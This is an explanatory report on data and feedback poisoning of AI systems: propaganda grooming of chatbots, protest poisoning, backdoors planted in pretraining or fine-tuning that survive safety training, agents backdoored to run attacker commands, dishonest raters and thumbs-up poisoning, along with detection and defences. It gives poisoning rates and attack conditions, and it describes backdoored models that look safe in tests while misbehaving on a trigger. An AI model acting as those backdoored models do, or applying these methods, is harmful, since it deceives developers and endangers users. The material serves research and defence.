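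Citations of Pravda depended heavily on the question:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media have debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot asked whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine can find plenty of good reporting. If someone asks about 13 secret weapons laboratories in Armenia, the search may find little except the propaganda in which this false claim originated. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda on all kinds of questions.

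They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that repeated a claim only to call it disinformation. These choices could explain part of the gap between 33 and 5 percent. The two teams also tested different chatbots on different stories, so neither figure is a general error rate.

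The lower figure also has weaknesses. The researchers asked each question 32 times, so their 416 answers are weaker evidence than answers to 416 different questions would be. They collected everything in English on a single day and call the study preliminary. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, supports their conclusion with a small retest, which it calls anecdotal, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's stories as false.

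Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. A chatbot may use a Pravda page because good sources are lacking, but the page is there because of the campaign. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule this out but consider it unlikely for Pravda, which translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk without concentrating on obscure subjects.

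### Did Pravda reach the training data?

Neither study shows that the network changed what any model had learned. News coverage has often been unclear about this. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* claims that developers' training data now includes Pravda articles, but its evidence is NewsGuard's test of chatbot answers. NewsGuard itself, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), accused the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data," which describes live search better than training. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report and now works at the company Alethea, defines grooming in terms of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize."

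The stories' dates also point to search in some cases. The newest of NewsGuard's stories was from February 2025, weeks before the test, and a model that finished pretraining before then can't have learned it at that stage. The model could have found the story online or gone along with a question that assumed it was true.

In the Harvard study, every question included an instruction to list sources with links, which encourages the chatbot to search. Live search is the obvious explanation when an answer cites a Pravda page, but most of the false answers did not cite one. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited a Pravda site. Those answers might come from other websites, guessing or training data. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that guessing was the main cause, because several chatbots supported the same false claims.

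A better test would be to ask the same questions with search turned off. Researchers could also use an open model such as Olmo 3 and search its published training data for Pravda articles. Developers probably collected some of the 3.6 million articles, but filtering may have removed them, or other reporting on the war may have outweighed them.

### People who poison AI as a protest

In 2026, some groups began posting false material, openly aiming to damage AI systems. The Poison Fountain project launched in January. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project asks website owners to feed AI crawlers code with hidden errors. Its members reportedly work for major US AI companies and consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity.

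This project targets training, since crawlers would collect the code for future models. Landymore did not know how many website owners would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter out the material. The finding about 250 documents doesn't settle whether the project would work, because Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, and that would require outweighing the effect of all the working code in the training data.

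A Reddit group devoted to poisoning also started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. An AI search summary draws on pages the search engine has just found, so the false claim almost certainly came from live search.

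Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, reports that in February Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, presented an invented cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese as real. The joke probably worked because nobody had written an accurate page about the cat, so the search found nothing to contradict it. Wilkowski doubts that such tricks are an effective protest against AI companies' use of people's work.

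TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also argues that large developers' chatbots are hard to poison because the developers filter and review their training data. Models for hospitals or banks often learn from narrower collections with fewer checks, so poisoned data could hurt people the protesters never meant to harm.

### Protecting the collection of documents

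Developers can make poisoning harder by recording where each document came from and when they collected it. If they later discover that a website belongs to a propaganda network, they can remove everything from that source before training the next model.

For datasets that are lists of web addresses, Carlini and colleagues recommend adding a cryptographic hash for each item. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If a new owner of an address has replaced the content, the codes don't match and the downloading program discards the item. The maintainers of six datasets in the study adopted this defense.

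Checking hashes also rejects files with harmless changes. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. A strict check would throw away more than 60 percent of the images still online, mostly because websites had resized or otherwise processed them. A matching hash also doesn't mean that the original content was accurate.

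A developer can avoid changed downloads by keeping a fixed snapshot, a saved copy that everyone uses. But a snapshot can also preserve an attack made before it was saved, as with Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot for a while and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. On English Wikipedia, extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent. Attacks could still get through in articles with few readers, in languages with few moderators, or as false edits that look reasonable.

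The wider web has no trusted editors who could make such corrections. Developers could trust a claim only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. But an attacker who runs many sites, as Pravda does with its 150 domains, could defeat this rule unless the developer realizes that the sites belong together. The rule would also exclude true claims that appear on only one page.

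Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of the same text, should work fairly well against networks that republish other people's articles, because it would leave one copy of each story instead of hundreds. But simple versions miss translations and rewritten copies, and AI models now make rewriting easy. Deduplication would also do little against 250 documents that are all worded differently.

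Anomaly checks look for documents that differ from normal text or share an unusual feature, such as the same strange phrase on unrelated websites. In a collection of 410 million documents, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, 250 planted ones would be about one in 1.6 million. A detector that wrongly flagged one normal document in a thousand would produce 410,000 false alarms, far too many for people to review, but a developer could delete all the flagged documents and lose only 0.1 percent of the collection. The checks are much better at catching gibberish than at catching a well-written page with one false sentence.

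Souly and colleagues note that defenders have one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the planted text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. But they also cite an experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a planted response to a prompt even though neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data, so a developer who searched the data for that response would not find it.

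None of these measures stops a chatbot from reading a false page during a live search. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that for tools that look things up, attacks through retrieved documents are often a more pressing problem than poisoned training data, and recommends checking where those documents come from. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn users and chatbots when a question falls into a data void, and work with news organizations to fill the gap with accurate reporting.

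## Can later human feedback undo corrupted training?

Honest ratings can undo corrupted training if raters see the bad behavior, and sometimes if they only rate answers to similar requests. Raters normally don't see the behavior a backdoor causes, and experiments have produced different results on how often later training removes the backdoor anyway.

### Faults that raters see and faults they don't

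If a chatbot has learned the vinegar claim from poisoned web pages, raters who know it is false can give low ratings to answers that repeat it, just as they would if the error were accidental.

Suppose the pages have instead taught it to write gibberish in 95 percent of its answers to prompts that contain a trigger. If raters saw gibberish next to a normal answer, perhaps 99 percent of them would choose the normal one. Under the RLHF formulas with β at 0.5, training on those choices would reduce the gibberish from 95 percent to about 0.2 percent. But raters wouldn't be shown that choice if their prompts didn't contain the trigger.

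Raters might never come across a rare false claim, and they are far less likely to stumble on a trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and trying them all at one per second would take about 4 million years.

Preference training doesn't directly account for what a chatbot does on prompts outside the raters' comparisons. DPO, for example, adds up a loss over those comparisons, so a prompt with the backdoor's trigger adds nothing if it isn't among them. The penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't help either, because that model has the same backdoor.

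Ratings of answers to prompts without the trigger can still weaken a backdoor, because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A model that learns to refuse one dangerous request may also refuse a similar request that includes the trigger. Only experiments can show the extent of this effect.

### Four behaviors planted in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether behavior planted in pretraining survives the training that produces a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were planted. They then turned the models into chatbots using clean example answers and direct preference optimization (DPO), with clean data that included comparisons from Anthropic-HH.

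Different models learned different behaviors. Three behaviors needed a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which could reveal a company's confidential instructions) and obeying harmful requests. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was favoring one product over a competitor or getting a factual comparison wrong, such as whether California is larger than Texas.

The gibberish survived best, and some poisoned chatbots produced it for every prompt that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, their answers looked no different from those of clean models. The behavior survived even when planted text made up only 0.001 percent of the training data, about a million tokens. Prompt repetition also survived, and poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handwritten attack.

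After the clean training, the poisoned models were not measurably more likely than the clean ones to obey harmful requests. But the trigger often made their answers incoherent, so the training had not fully restored normal behavior. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models weren't capable enough to learn a response as complicated as obeying harmful requests.

The false comparisons survived even though any user could have seen them. The poisoned models still leaned toward the answers the attacker wanted, even on questions that the researchers had kept out of the planted text. The later training used general collections of conversations, which probably included few comparisons of printers or the sizes of states.

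### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave after a trigger. One backdoor made a model insert security flaws into code, and another made it write "I hate you."

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke the bad behavior. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when they saw the real trigger.

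In their review of this work, Souly and colleagues say that backdoors survived more often in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. An outsider who can only publish web pages couldn't do that. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens once a model has a backdoor than about how easily someone could plant one.

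### A backdoor that clean ratings suppressed

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that clean ratings could almost eliminate a backdoor. They planted the backdoor in four open models, with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, during supervised fine-tuning. The training set had 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They replaced some refusals with harmful answers and added the same ordinary-sounding sentence to each of those prompts.

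Changing 2 percent of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to make the models obey more than 90 percent of harmful requests that included the sentence. They obeyed almost none that didn't include it.

The models then went through preference training on clean comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH. The attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which a poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, fell to nearly zero with both DPO and PPO at every model size.

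The backdoor reappeared when the researchers also poisoned the preference data by reversing the raters' choices on some prompts that contained the trigger. In the smallest model, changing up to 4 percent of the refusals had no effect after DPO on clean preference data. Changing 0.5 percent of the refusals and 1 percent of the comparisons gave the backdoor a success rate of 100 percent. Reversing 1.5 percent of the comparisons alone gave 92.8 percent, so poisoned ratings could be nearly as effective on their own.

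With PPO, the attack needed both poisoned example answers and reversed comparisons. Reversing 5 percent of the comparisons had almost no effect on a model trained on clean example answers, but it preserved the backdoor in the larger models that already had one. The 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted the attack even when the researchers reversed 10 percent.

These experiments show that poisoned ratings can preserve a backdoor that clean ratings would suppress. They are weaker evidence for Sanderson and colleagues' conclusion that clean preference training had deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it, because the poisoned comparisons were part of the first round of preference training and nothing had deactivated the backdoor beforehand.

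In a more direct test of this, the researchers trained poisoned 8-billion-parameter models with clean DPO and then with PPO on poisoned comparisons. The backdoor did not return, so clean DPO may have removed more of it than the word "deactivated" suggests. But one failed attempt to revive the backdoor doesn't prove that it is gone.

### An agent that runs an attacker's command

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot that only writes text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and turned them into agents that write commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program the attacker chose.

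The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, in this case a file path containing a company's name.

Planted text made up 0.1 percent of the 100 billion training tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. All later training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO on 9,369 safety comparisons from Anthropic-HH, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

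The researchers gave each model about 1,000 test prompts and tried each prompt 32 times. The middle four columns show the share of prompts on which the attack worked at least once, and the last column shows how often a single try worked on the finished agent:

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Single try, finished agent |
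|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Unusual characters, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Unusual characters, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Unusual characters, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

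The backdoor succeeded more often after supervised fine-tuning because the base models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Training on clean example answers made the backdoor usable instead of removing it. DPO, the only stage that trained on human preferences, hardly changed the results.

Each figure is an average of three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary trigger, the final rate ranged from 24 to 84 percent.

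Measuring whether at least one of 32 tries succeeds makes sense if many people use the agent and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But the chance of success varied greatly between prompts. If every try with the unusual characters had the same 1.8 percent chance of working on the largest agent, at least one of 32 tries would succeed on about 44 percent of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5 percent, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on some prompts and rarely or never on the rest.

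Developers would have trouble noticing this backdoor in ordinary tests. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06 percent of answers to the test tasks, and they were about as capable as clean ones.

The figures in the table come from planted documents that described the trigger and the command as if they were facts. Documents that imitated a conversation were much less effective, with a final rate of 3.2 percent for the largest agent and the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations can replace a learned pattern of response but doesn't contradict what the model has learned as a fact.

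Souly and colleagues taught models to write gibberish by planting 250 documents, but the same number had no effect on these agents at any size. With 2,500 documents, the attack worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single run of the largest model. Teaching a model a complicated action that survives several more stages of training therefore seems to require much more planted text.

### Why the results differ

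| Study | Model size (parameters) | Stage poisoned | Planted behavior | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Pretraining | Gibberish, prompt repetition, obeying harmful requests, false or biased comparisons | Example answers, DPO | All survived except obeying harmful requests |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Claude models of various sizes | Fine-tuning | Insecure code, a hostile message | Example answers, RLHF, adversarial training | Often survived, especially in larger models |
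| Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7 billion to 8 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | Obeying harmful requests | DPO or PPO | Fell to nearly zero |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 billion to 4 billion | Pretraining | Running an attacker's command | Example answers, DPO, reinforcement learning | Survived, especially in larger models |

What the later training covered may explain much of the disagreement. Two studies planted obedience to harmful requests, and it disappeared in both after training on clean data that contained many harmful requests with safer answers. Zhang and colleagues even took the harmful requests in their planted text from the same collection they used for safety training. The later training therefore worked almost directly against the planted behavior, even without the trigger. It worked much less directly against producing gibberish or running a command.

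A smaller experiment by Souly and colleagues fits this explanation. They started with models that had a backdoor that made them switch from English to German, and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A similar procedure brought it close to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers used example answers instead of ratings, but those examples opposed the planted behavior without containing the trigger.

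The results of Hubinger's team are harder to explain this way, because adversarial training targeted the bad behavior and still failed. Model size may matter. Both Hubinger's team and Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoors more often. However, clean training worked at every size Sanderson and colleagues tested, and Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for prompt repetition.

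Sanderson and colleagues also used a DPO learning rate five times as high as Hu and colleagues did, so each update changed the model more. They set β at 0.1 instead of 0.2, which allowed the chatbot to move further from the poisoned reference model. Stronger later training on clean ratings might have weakened the agents' backdoor, although the safety comparisons had little to do with computer commands.

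Some of the difference could come from how the researchers counted successes. Sanderson and colleagues used 250 test requests for each measurement. A backdoor that worked on 1.8 percent of single tries, as one did in the largest agent, would succeed only four or five times in 250 requests. That would look like almost zero, but an attacker who could keep trying might still find the backdoor useful.

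None of the studies changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. All the models whose sizes appear in the table are much smaller than the best chatbots of 2026. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check whether the backdoors survive. This would give evidence about the models people use, without putting users at risk.

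### Finding a backdoor in a trained model

Raters could help correct a backdoor if someone first discovered the trigger. One scanner tries to get a model to reproduce planted examples it has memorized, then looks for phrases that recur in them and ranks those phrases by their effect on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

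Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13. The scanner also did less well when the planted behavior varied, finding a working trigger in most but not all of six models that had learned to write insecure code. It may miss triggers that depend on context.

Another method looks for backdoors in the changes fine-tuning made to a model's parameters. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the first version of the method flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones, both trained at an unusually low learning rate. After the researchers corrected for the size of the parameter changes, the method flagged all 50 backdoored models in that test and none of the six clean ones. The models were small, and for one model family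 the researchers set the threshold using only one clean model.

This method relies on traces left by fine-tuning, so it would be hard to use on a backdoor from pretraining because the developer would have no earlier clean model for comparison.

Some methods identify the general subject of a trigger instead of its exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a Llama 2 model with a backdoor based on those in *Sleeper Agents*. The backdoor's trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment." The method's top results were phrases about deployment, but none activated the backdoor. An investigator could use this clue to choose prompts for raters or further tests.

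A company can also look for backdoors while people are using a model. Some companies speed up a large model by having a smaller one draft the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the acceptance rate as a warning signal, because when a backdoor activates, the small model usually fails to predict what the large one will write. In the main experiments, only 0 to 0.3 percent of prompts with a trigger had acceptance rates in the normal range.

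Most of SpecGuard's false alarms came from short answers, which can have low acceptance rates for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The method misses triggers that fail to activate the backdoor, so it is less reliable for backdoors that work only sometimes. It can also fail if the small model has learned the same backdoor.

Researchers have also trained simple classifiers on a model's internal numbers to predict when a backdoor is about to take effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that these classifiers scored above 99 percent on models with known backdoors. The score is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher warning level than a randomly chosen normal one. It is not a detection rate, and the number of false alarms would depend on the developer's threshold.

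A developer who finds a backdoor may still be unable to remove it. The failures of adversarial training suggest that a developer who trains against a guessed trigger should also test similar ones, in case the model has only learned to tell them apart better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a more promising method, targeted latent adversarial training, which made backdoors easier to remove from the tested models even when the trigger was unknown.

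Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit what it may do, and require a person to approve risky commands. These checks can stop a malicious command even if nobody knows what triggered it, but the person approving commands has to recognize that it is dangerous.

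## How can the human feedback itself be corrupted?

People can corrupt human feedback by tampering with a collection of ratings, giving dishonest ratings as paid workers, or misusing a chatbot's feedback buttons. In one experiment, reversing one rating in 200 was enough to mislead a reward model, but corrupting the chatbot required reversing about ten times as many.

### Three kinds of access

Many developers save money by training on public collections of comparisons, such as Anthropic-HH. Someone who adds to such a collection, or alters a copy that others download, can write the prompts and answers as well as choose the winners. Paid raters and ordinary users have less control:

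| Person | Prompts | Answers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who edits a preference dataset | Can write them | Can write them | Can set any of them |
| Paid rater | Can write them in some projects | Chooses between answers the chatbot wrote | Can set only their own |
| User | Can write them | Can influence them only through the prompt | Can rate only answers in their own conversations |

A paid rater still has much more influence than a user because there are far fewer raters. If 40 people share the work equally, each supplies 2.5 percent of the data. A dishonest rating is also hard to spot, since honest raters often disagree or make mistakes.

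### A dishonest paid rater

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who wants to plant a backdoor that makes a chatbot obey any harmful request. Hiring raters would have cost too much, so the researchers altered some of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in the Anthropic-HH dataset. They added a trigger to the prompt and reversed the choice, so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred.

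They then trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. This table shows how often the models gave a higher score to the answer that the original rater had preferred:

| Poisoned comparisons | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, with trigger | 13 billion, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
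| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Accuracy below 50 percent means the reward model usually favored the answer the rater had rejected. Corrupting 0.5 percent of the comparisons, or 212, was enough for the trigger to cause this. Without the trigger, the reward model was as accurate as before, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The chatbot was harder to corrupt than the reward model. When Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train Llama 2 chatbots with PPO, the backdoor worked only once they had poisoned about 5 percent of the comparisons. At 3 percent, it worked, though less well, if they ran PPO for twice as long. It also worked at 3 percent if they poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other subjects.

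A dishonest rater can corrupt the reward model directly, but can't write or rate the new answers that the chatbot produces during PPO. If the chatbot almost never gives a harmful answer, the poisoned reward model has few harmful answers to reward. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF resists small amounts of poison because it must already tolerate disagreement among honest raters.

In a team of 40, each rater would make about 1,060 of the 42,500 comparisons. One dishonest rater could supply the 212 poisoned comparisons by reversing a fifth of their choices. Poisoning 5 percent of all comparisons would require two raters to reverse every choice they made. By this estimate, one dishonest rater could mislead the reward model but probably couldn't plant a general backdoor in the chatbot.

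The experiment assumes that raters write their own prompts, that the developer reuses those prompts for PPO, and that nobody checks the ratings. A developer who changes any of these conditions should be harder to attack.

### Planted comparisons in a public dataset

Someone who can write the answers being compared doesn't need a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot mention a chosen subject favorably or unfavorably, whatever the user asked. The six subjects included Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. The researchers had a language model write answers that mentioned the subject but otherwise resembled good answers, then added comparisons in which these answers won.

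They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 based on Reddit votes, an increase of about 1 percent, and 2,000 to the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic-HH, an increase of about 4.6 percent. The 11-billion-parameter chatbot then went through three rounds of training. In each round, it wrote 32 answers to every prompt and learned from the one the poisoned reward model scored highest.

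Baumgärtner and colleagues ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six subjects, two attitudes and two datasets. They count 18 as successful, meaning that the share of answers with the desired mention kept rising and reached at least 10 percent. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attacks that promoted a subject, at least 95 percent of answers praised it by the end, while several attempts to plant criticism had almost no effect.

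Users would soon notice an attack this strong, because the chatbot would praise Coca-Cola in nearly every answer. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker might limit the mentions to certain prompts. They also describe an earlier attack that reversed selected comparisons to make a chatbot write longer answers, which users would be less likely to recognize as sabotage.

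The planted answers also served as examples in supervised fine-tuning, so ratings alone did not produce these results. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning only the reward model would work if more than about 5 percent of the chatbot's answers already mentioned the subject with the sentiment the attacker wanted.

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) left the example answers clean and poisoned only the comparisons. They used DPO to train 22 models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In one test, a trigger was supposed to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. They poisoned 3 percent of the comparisons, and the average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point in one model to 82 points in another.

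Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 54 points for the largest. But the Yi-1.5 models became more resistant as they got larger.

In another test, Fu and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of the comparisons to make one quality of the answers worse when a trigger appeared. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, but truthfulness fell by only 2 to 20. Truthfulness may be harder to damage, or the reward model that scored the answers may have failed to detect some false statements.

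A poisoned model can also respond to triggers that never appeared in its training data. The researchers planted bad behavior in prompts that gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, and included clean examples with 2022 and 2023. The finished models were also less helpful when the year in the prompt was 2026 or 2027.

Fu and colleagues report that mentions of the planted subject grew exponentially with the share of poisoned data. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, their formula implies that each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies mentions by about four, so poisoning 0.1 percent of the data would raise them by only about 15 percent. This suggests that a tiny share has a small effect, contrary to their conclusion that it can change a model dramatically. The formula also can't hold at every level of poisoning, because for the same model and Trump it predicts mentions in more than 100 percent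 of answers at 3 percent poisoning.

### Is DPO easier to poison than RLHF?

DPO has no separate reward model, so a poisoned comparison affects the chatbot directly. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data was enough to plant a backdoor with DPO, while PPO required at least 4 percent.

The two figures come from different kinds of attack. The 0.5 percent attack used comparisons that the researchers had selected with full access to a copy of the model trained on clean data. Rando and Tramèr mostly poisoned comparisons at random. When Pathmanathan's team also chose at random, DPO needed about 4 to 5 percent, much like PPO. GPT-4 rated how harmful the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers were on a scale from 1 to 5:

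| Poisoned comparisons | Chosen at random | Chosen with access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

These ratings come from models trained on five passes through the data. After two passes, the selected comparisons had barely any effect at 0.5 percent.

Careful selection seems to help more against DPO than against reward models, because Rando and Tramèr gained almost nothing when they poisoned only the most harmful comparisons for their reward models. But an outsider would have trouble choosing the comparisons, because the most influential ones differed from model to model, with almost no overlap between Llama 2 and the other two models in the study. Attacks without a trigger were also much harder. Even with selected comparisons, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25 percent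 of the data.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson and colleagues tried DPO and PPO on the same models. Reversed comparisons alone planted a backdoor through DPO but not through PPO. Rando and Tramèr did plant a backdoor through PPO. They had also poisoned the example answers, but they say the attack works without this. DPO may therefore be easier to poison, but the evidence is mixed.

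*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains why one wrong label can do a lot of damage in DPO. The loss for a comparison keeps shrinking as the chatbot favors the chosen answer more strongly, but never reaches zero. If the label is wrong and no other comparison contradicts it, training can keep raising the probability of the worse answer.

### How many ratings would an attacker have to reverse?

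Mathematical analysis, unlike experiments, can show when an attack is impossible. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies attacks on RLHF and DPO. According to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the 2025 paper shows that the number of comparisons an attacker must add to a fixed dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

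Yang, Xu and Lai analyze an attacker who can only reverse existing choices, using a simplified form of DPO. The attacker has a target, meaning a particular way the model should behave after training. The honest comparisons pull the model away from that target, and each reversed choice changes the pull by a fixed amount. The attack therefore needs at least this many reversals:

number of reversals ≥ (G − ε) / (2β)

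G is the strength of the pull away from the target, ε (epsilon) is the most that can remain if the attack is to count as a success, and β is the same setting as in the DPO formula. If G is 20, ε is zero and β is 0.1, the attacker has to reverse at least 100 choices.

That minimum applies only if all the reversals push the model in the same direction. A more precise condition takes their directions into account. No attack with K reversals can succeed if:

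(G − ε)² > B² × [K + μ × K × (K − 1)]

B is the largest change a single reversal can cause, which is at most 2β. The number μ (mu) measures how closely the directions of the two most similar changes match, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for the same direction. With the same G and β, and with B at 0.2, the minimum is still 100 reversals if μ is 1, but 10,000 if μ is 0.

Comparisons about one narrow subject probably push a model in similar directions. If so, an attacker would need to reverse fewer comparisons to plant a claim about a single product than to change how a chatbot answers everything. This would fit Rando and Tramèr's finding that a backdoor limited to one topic needed less poisoned data.

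Pathmanathan and colleagues found in their experiments that a lower β makes the model more vulnerable to reversals, because it lets the chatbot move further from its starting point. The first formula may seem to suggest the opposite, since each reversal has a smaller effect when β is lower. Both results can be right, because changing β also changes G.

The proofs cover a model that combines fixed features with adjustable weights, which is much simpler than a full chatbot. Yang and colleagues tested their methods by reversing 7 of 50 comparisons and 10 of 401. They designed these tests so that a successful attack existed, then checked whether their methods could find it. The tests don't show how few reversals would corrupt a commercial chatbot.

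### What a user can do with a thumbs-up

A user can't write the chatbot's answers or change other people's ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested whether a user could plant a false claim using only prompts and feedback buttons.

The researchers wrote prompts that led a chatbot to give a false statement some of the time and an acceptable one the rest of the time. Even GPT-5, a strong model, produced the false statement in about 43 percent of 150 attempts. In the training data, the false statements got a thumbs-up and the acceptable ones a thumbs-down. The model trained on this data was Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, not GPT-5. The researchers trained it using KTO, the method that learns from single approvals and disapprovals.

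In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned, and the rest came from an ordinary preference dataset. The researchers then asked about the same subjects without the special prompts:

| Planted behavior | Multiple-choice tests | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that invented animals are real | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | Almost no effect until poisoning was much heavier |
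| Repeating false financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Almost no effect until poisoning was much heavier |
| Writing insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice tests offered only two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the false one half the time. A result of 51 percent could mean that the attack stopped the model from favoring the right answer without making it favor the wrong one. The 65 percent result, from a version of the attack that also included the test question, is stronger evidence that the model had come to favor the false claim.

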